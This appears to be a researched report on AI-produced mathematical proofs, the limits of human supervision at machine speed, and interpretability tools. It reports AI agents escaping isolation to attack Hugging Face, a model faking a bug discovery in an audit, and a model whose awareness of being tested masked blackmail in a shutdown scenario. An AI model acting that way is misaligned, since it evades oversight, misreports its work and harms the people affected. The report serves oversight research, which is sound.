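OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws to fluids such as air and water. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

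On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The Clay Institute's official problem statement accepts this as an answer, but *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the proof leaves open what happens without a force. Even so, Dallas Albritton, a mathematician who was not involved, said it is "a huge deal to know the answer" in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

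OpenAI's staff chose the problem and steered the search. On 1 September, they heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others looked for flows that blow up.

The staff also assigned some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the Navier–Stokes proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

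The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. A single copy running at Ultrafast's top speed of 750 tokens a second would need five and a half years to write that much, so running many copies at once was essential. But the agents built on each other's results, and people helped decide which results to share, so the simple calculation for independent attempts does little to explain why this search succeeded.

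The proof also relied on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier, in which a carefully designed outside force helps bring about the blowup, according to Scientific American. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a blowup result for the Euler equations with a force. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's.

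Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and acknowledges that the two were first to prove blowup for the forced Euler equations. It also says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can compare the finished proofs but can't inspect the training data.

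The Lean version is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the accompanying 166-page paper is correct, because the two contain different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that one estimate is weaker in the Lean code than in the paper, and that another differs in both its content and its proof.

They show how this can happen with a simple example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial, but with the wrong factors, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The model corrected the factors, and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

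Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore seems to be proved, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof still have to check it themselves.

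### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

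If that account is right, people contributed far less to most of these papers than to the Navier–Stokes proof. It is less clear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialized or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Posing such problems would be a significant ability, since Epoch's test measures only whether a model can solve problems that people have already found.

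No one can calculate a success rate from the release either. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one family may cover several problems, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The others need human readers to check them, and errors soon appeared. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI revised 14 more, mostly to repair proofs or correct statements. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version may contain serious errors.

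News reports disagree about whether anyone independent has approved OpenAI's collection of AI-written math papers. Engadget writes that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since a small panel could hardly have checked hundreds of papers in so many fields.

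Many of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Others were impressed. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics, and Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

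### The claims of October and November

Three weeks later, OpenAI said its model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe most of the forces between particles. Five outside physicists accepted the claim on 10 November after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published the code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members don't claim to understand fully.

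The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model mainly contributed an enormous amount of skilled labour to an approach that a person had already found. Large numbers of copies of a model are well suited to that kind of work. Witten thinks a solution to the second half of the problem, for which no such approach exists, is probably still far off.

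On 20 November, Alpöge posted a proof that he and Claude had produced of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. The same day, he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming Navier–Stokes blowup without outside force.

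James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain the Riemann proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. The newspaper's other article says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the real problem. Both may be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs. Neither article reports any outside confirmation of the new Navier–Stokes paper, and its authors had yet to release a numerical calculation the proof depends on.

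### Disputed results outside mathematics

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

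According to the group, people had found the subject and worked on it for years before Claude contributed. Claude may still have noticed something they had missed. Judging that would require comparing what the group knew beforehand with what Claude added, and no program can do this the way Lean checks a proof.

Experiments in AI research show more clearly what the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

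Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and the original authors may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. Still, they knew the questions better than anyone. The agents also had a considerable advantage, because people had already found questions worth studying.

### Whether success depends on cheap checking

Most of the well-supported discoveries are in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. This fits METR's finding that models did much worse on open-ended tasks. Automatic checks make models easier to train and let a system discard thousands of failures during a search without taking up anyone's time.

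Fast checks also make a discovery easier to demonstrate, which may exaggerate the pattern. Lean can verify a correct proof within a day, whereas confirming a correct idea about a disease may take years of experiments. Some good ideas from AI systems may therefore still be unconfirmed. Companies that want to show progress also have a reason to choose problems where they can quickly prove success.

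The best counterexample is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. The proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing and could not easily be checked in Lean. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version could cite.

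Adamczewski and Bloom count this solution among the AI solutions that marked a turning point, because the problem was famous and many mathematicians had worked on it. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it had led to further work by others by August. A model can therefore make an important discovery without a program to check its answers. This case is still an exception, though, and it comes from mathematics, where an expert can judge a short proof by reading it, without waiting for an experiment.

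A second, less famous example is First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In its second round, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four systems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 written answers, and experts would have to referee the answers from every new system too. Models can evidently succeed when only people can check the work, but checking then takes far more expert time.

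None of these tests covers finding the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his research, working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. A field may take years to recognize a good question, so a system that generates thousands of questions a day has no quick way to learn which ones are good.

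## How speed and volume outrun human supervisors

A wrong proof does little harm before anyone reads it, so mathematicians could check the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October at their own pace. But an agent that sends payments or changes files can do damage before anyone looks at its work. People who supervise such agents therefore face two limits. Response delay is the time from the start of a harmful action to when human intervention takes effect. Review capacity is how much output the available people can check properly in a given time.

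Hiring more staff helps mainly with review capacity. Ten reviewers can read roughly ten times as many reports as one, but they won't understand a single alarm in a tenth of the time.

### Counting the actions before a stop

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and wait for the decision to take effect. The agent keeps acting throughout:

actions before the stop = action rate × (time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect)

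Suppose an agent starts altering the wrong customer records, one every 2 seconds. An employee notices after 12 minutes, spends 10 minutes finding out what is happening and needs another 5 to get her manager's permission to stop it. The computer system then takes 3 minutes to lock the agent's account. The delay is 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, and the agent makes half a change per second:

0.5 × 1,800 = 900 altered records

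A thousand agents making the same mistake would alter 900,000 records. This could easily happen if the agents are copies of one model, since copies can share a blind spot. To limit the thousand agents to 900 records in total, the company would have to stop them within 1.8 seconds, barely enough time for a person to read an alarm.

The four times add up, so the longest matters most. In this example, locking the account instantly would save 90 of the 900 records, while an immediate alarm would save 360.

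The formula counts actions, which can be a poor guide to damage. The company may be able to undo the 900 changes in an afternoon if it has a backup, but an agent that deletes the only backup does all its damage in one action. No response is fast enough to prevent that, so the company has to require approval before any deletion or withhold the permission to delete altogether.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

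Trading software has acted faster than people for decades, and regulators have investigated its failures in detail. The programs in the two best-known cases were far simpler than a language model, so these cases show the effects of speed without much intelligence.

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, its software made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

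The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. When the new software went live, it switched the old function back on, and the eighth server sent orders without stopping.

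The order describes what went wrong at each stage of the response, though not how long each stage took. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind during heavy trading. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading.

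In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started making the same mistake as the eighth. The simple formula assumes a constant action rate, so it doesn't account for a supervisor who raises the rate by acting before understanding the problem.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average because its systems traded so fast, but the error lasted 45 minutes mostly because safeguards were missing. Starting at about 8:01, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened at 9:30. Staff generally didn't read messages of that kind. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would probably have acted within seconds.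 The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring someone to double-check the installation could have prevented the event.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling rate to the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price.

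High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. Mother Jones (2010), quoting the official findings, reported that the price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. In 14 seconds near the end of the fall, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The trading made the market look busy, though there were few real buyers. A program that sells faster when trading is heavy would speed up in response.

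Good human monitoring could have saved Knight a great deal of money, but even a supervisor who needed only one minute to detect, understand and stop a problem would have been too late to intervene in those 14 seconds.

It is also unclear who should have intervened. The selling program apparently did what its owner set it to do, and a supervisor at any one trading firm would probably have seen heavy trading but no malfunction. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that when different organisations' AI agents interact, they can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

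The two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. A short automatic halt had already interrupted the fall, without anyone needing to explain it first. A supervisor can sometimes stop a process before understanding the problem. Knight's staff might have saved much of their 45 minutes this way. But some alarms are false, and each unnecessary stop interrupts useful work.

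### How much people can read

A supervisor can stop a harmful process only after noticing it, and with language models this often means reading what they write. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review of reading studies by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. OpenAI's Ultrafast service can produce about 33,800 words a minute:

33,800 / 238 ≈ 142 readers

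All 142 readers would have to work at the same time, each on a different part of the text, without a break. Covering a whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 426 people. Even at the same model's standard speed of about 2,400 words a minute, one stream would need ten readers at a time.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one way, because few operators run a model continuously at top speed and much of what it writes needs no attention. But they also understate it, because they only count reading time, and checking takes longer. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts took 109 minutes on average to review work that GPT-5 had produced in about four and a half minutes. At that rate, one copy working without pause would keep about 24 experts busy. And if 142 people each read a small part of an argument, none of them may notice that its beginning contradicts its end.

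### What a random sample can reveal

Supervisors can read a random sample instead of everything. Suppose 0.1% of agents' messages are harmful and a reviewer recognizes every harmful one she reads. She has a 50% chance of finding at least one in 700 messages and a 95% chance in about 3,000. These odds hardly depend on the total number of messages, as long as it is much larger than the sample. At 100 words each, 3,000 messages take about 21 hours to read. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a common problem exists.

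Sampling is a poor way to find every harmful message. If 0.1% of a million messages are harmful, there are 1,000 of them, and a sample of 3,000 messages would contain about three. If only one of the million is harmful, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. A clean sample of 3,000 is fairly good evidence that the harmful share is below 0.1%, but the million could still contain several hundred harmful messages.

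The reviewer may also miss harmful messages that she reads. If she recognizes only half of them, she must read about 6,000 messages to have a 95% chance of catching one. Some harmful plans may be impossible to recognize from a single message because each step looks harmless. She also usually reads the sample after the agents have acted, so catching a harmful message may only limit further damage.

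### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already have more AI output than their staff can easily check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the code.

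The company came close to its target after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
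| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The amount of unreviewed code grew more than the percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests the team produced before the change, about 11 had no human review. Afterwards, the same team produced about 310, and about 99 of those had none. That is roughly a ninefold increase, though the baseline periods for the two measures may not match exactly.

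The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that people had little spare capacity for close review, and that the additional work went to quick approvals and automated reviewers.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The small fall in the merge rate is weak evidence about quality, because lenient or automated review changes what it takes for a pull request to be merged.

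Human review may rarely have caught anything important in routine changes, or the problems may not have come to light yet. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, and with fewer people reading the code, some faults may stay hidden longer. A security weakness that nobody has exploited would not appear in these figures. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss such defects and say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

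They are more confident that using AI raised output, although developers chose when to start. When they compared developers with colleagues in the same month, to remove changes that affected everyone, the gain fell from 2.1 times to about 1.5. They regard the company as a favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. They advise companies to plan review capacity as deliberately as output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

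Reviews have become less detailed elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with traces of AI and 46% for other code. Comments on the other code may have fallen because reviewers have less time for all code, or because much of it contains AI work that left no trace.

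*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people used AI to write code for open-source projects, most of their pull requests closed without an explicit review. Projects also approved newcomers' AI-assisted contributions faster, and with less scrutiny, than those of core members. These changes may have been small or simple, so the speed alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

### How developers check their agents

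Review counts show how often people checked code, but not what they did during those checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents for work at least weekly. Twelve worked at the same technology company as the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They preferred to set limits in advance, agree on a plan with the agent and check the result. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Two also found that correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable. One had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, losing the work even when they noticed a mistake early.

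Checking the finished code was hard because the developers hadn't written it. One spent a long time trying to change a font size in agent-written code. After each correction they also felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
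- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut can fail. An agent may depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. Skimming finds mistakes that look strange, but a model's mistakes often look normal. The fourth shortcut removes the check where the developer most needs it. One participant had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had been learning for less than a month, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

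Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing answers helps if the agents make different mistakes, but models often give similar answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The people they interviewed checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents run freely on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on that person to know what it did. The interviews can't show how many errors slipped through, and they took place when agents handled much shorter tasks than the best ones do now. The shortcuts were safer on small tasks, but a developer who checks a week's worth of agent work by reading the agent's plan is taking a much larger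 risk.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The two can reinforce each other, because a tired reviewer is more likely to accept the system's judgement, and a reviewer who already trusts the system has less reason to stay alert.

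Fatigue is hard to avoid when almost every request is harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval once a minute during an eight-hour day, and one request in a thousand is harmful. The reviewer sees 480 requests a day and a harmful one about every two days. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.9% of the time. Close reading would keep seeming like a waste of effort to her, and her employer might see only that she was quick and almost never wrong.

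People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their own minds. In the usual form of approval, the reviewer sees the agent's proposal first, so her approval isn't the independent judgement it seems to be.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage accumulates. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to take over when the machine fails. A developer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to spot bad code. This would reduce review capacity even if the number of reviewers and the amount of output stayed the same.

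The support for these claims varies. Research on automation bias and loss of vigilance began decades before AI agents existed, while the evidence on agents themselves is newer and relies more on users' accounts of their own behaviour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that cites other people's studies, including the interview study of 17 developers that Passi co-wrote. It makes a good case that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't measure how weak, which probably depends on how many requests the reviewer gets and how often she finds a real problem.

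### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, which METR later investigated.

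The dates show how far people were behind:

- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.
- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published reports on what had happened.

Nine days after the attack began, and a week after it ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the break-in four days earlier.

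Speed contributed to this. If the agents had worked at a tenth of their actual pace, the same attack would have lasted 20 to 30 days, and OpenAI would have found them before it was half over. But the volume of text doesn't explain the delay. At an assumed 100 words each, 70,000 messages would take about 490 hours to read, or roughly a week's work for a dozen people. Reading a sample would have been much quicker, and because more than half the agents took part, the attack was probably a common subject. If one message in ten mentioned it, a reviewer who read 29 at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one mention.

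Even that would have been more than necessary. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so a single message between them was a sign that something had gone wrong. An automated monitor could have raised an alarm without understanding the message. Most of the nine days therefore looks like a failure to monitor the right thing, much like Knight's unread emails, although outsiders can't know how clear the signs were at the time.

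It took even longer to work out why the agents did it. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. That explanation came more than five weeks after OpenAI had moved to contain the agents, so, as in the flash crash, people were able to act before they understood the cause.

A person who received an alarm when the attack began would have had up to two or three days to stop it, ample time even for a slow decision. If the agents had been ten times as fast, the attack would have been over in five to seven hours, and if it had started late in the evening, the person on call might have slept through it.

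## Why poorly understood internals make supervision harder

OpenAI could contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face without knowing why they had done it. Deciding what such agents may safely do next is much harder without that knowledge, because a supervisor who doesn't understand a system can't easily tell whether a fault will return or which permissions would make the system dangerous.

### Opacity depends on the observer and the time

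The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of this problem in his 2009 work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge, such as the steps that determine whether its result is right. He called a process essentially opaque to her if her nature means she could never know them all, for example because there are more steps than anyone could read in a lifetime.

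The Knight Capital failure shows why the definition mentions a time. The old function behind the failure was ordinary code, and investigators could later explain it exactly. But it was opaque to Knight's staff that morning because they couldn't find it in time. A fast system can therefore be opaque when people need to understand it, even if they could understand it later.

Language models are opaque in this way too. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog by academics, points out that neither users nor engineers can examine the steps behind a model's output in real time. But extra time helps much less with a model than it did with Knight's software. A developer can save every number computed in a forward pass and study the file for a month without learning why the model produced one word rather than another.

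That developer knows every step in one sense, so Humphreys's definition may not cover the case. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the definition is too narrow, and that having too many computations to follow is only part of what makes a simulation opaque. Most accounts also attribute opacity to the observer's limits, such as a lack of technical skill. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity doesn't come from the observer. If he is right, an employer can't remove all opacity by training reviewers better or giving them more time.

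### Calculation, reasons and product

Suppose a bank's payment agent approves a large invoice, then rewrites part of the payment software so that similar invoices go through faster. The employee who supervises it may fail to understand any of three things:

- **The calculation:** how billions of multiplications turned the text of the invoice into an approval.
- **The reasons:** whether the agent approved the invoice because it matched an order, or because a line in it claimed that the manager had already agreed.
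- **The product:** what the rewritten software will do with next month's invoices.

People can understand one part of an AI's work without understanding the others. The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills result didn't fully understand the written proof, which is the product. When AlphaZero plays chess, anyone can see which pawn it moved, but even a grandmaster may not understand why.

For most jobs, the calculation itself probably matters least. The bank employee doesn't need to follow the arithmetic inside the model, just as she doesn't need to follow the chemistry in a colleague's brain. The calculation is useful mainly as a way to check the model's reasons without relying on what the model writes about them.

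### Tracing a calculation with attribution graphs

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. A model's basic units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each one often takes part in several unrelated tasks. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it". Their largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features.

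For one prompt and one output token, software then calculates how strongly each active feature influenced each later one:

influence of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × strength of the connection from *s* to *t*

The features and their influences form a network called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software removes the weak ones. Removing them typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections may still remain. A researcher then sorts features with similar roles into labelled groups.

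In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation and not the original model, this explanation was still a hypothesis. The researchers tested it on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

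The method can also show that a model's account of its own work is wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

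Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only a small part of the calculation. In tests on a smaller model, the imitation chose the same next token as the original on about half the prompts. The researchers correct its errors separately for each prompt, but they can't interpret the corrections. The graphs also don't explain attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier words to draw on.

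An attribution graph misses part of a model's calculation, so it is much better at showing that a mechanism exists than at showing that no other mechanism does. Supervisors often need to rule out other mechanisms. For example, a graph may show that a model had a sensible reason for approving an invoice, but the model may also have had a worse reason that the graph missed.

### Reading words from the J-space

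Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler method to find concepts that are active inside a model but absent from its output. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Call this list *h* at some middle layer. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* affects the final layer's list, both at that position and at later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts:

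*J* = average of (change in final list / change in *h*)

Multiplying *J* by the current *h* gives an estimate of what the model is disposed to write now or later. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the J-lens, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table of effects. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and the J-lens showed "orange".

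Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern of numbers, and the J-space consists of the states formed by combining a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers but strongly affects what the model reports. When the model had silently chosen soccer as its sport, swapping the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it answer "rugby". Across many such tests, replacing only the J-space part of a concept brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the rest of the concept, which is far larger.

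During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the J-lens readout when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception.

Another test placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented office where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fictional" appeared in its J-space. After the researchers removed the patterns for those words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model still behaved well in most runs, so recognizing the test was only part of the reason, but the original test scores would not have shown that it played any part.

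Like an attribution graph, the J-lens can't establish that a model is safe. It reads single tokens, so an idea with no one-word name may appear in pieces or not at all. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "blackmail" could indicate a plan, a temptation or a warning. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic notes that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, such as writing fluently and recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful reasoning passes through it.

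### From hours of work to cents

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. It expected to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to handle the thousands of words in a modern chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made software for producing the graphs publicly available, but people still had to interpret them.

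Automation has since taken over much of that work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups the parts of a graph and writes the labels, although a person still chooses the number of groups. It reproduced the earlier findings about state capitals on a model with 8 billion parameters. It also found parts of the network responsible for a model's harmful medical advice in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. *Circuit Oracle* goes further and uses agents to answer plain-language questions about a graph. On three tests, it roughly matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph.

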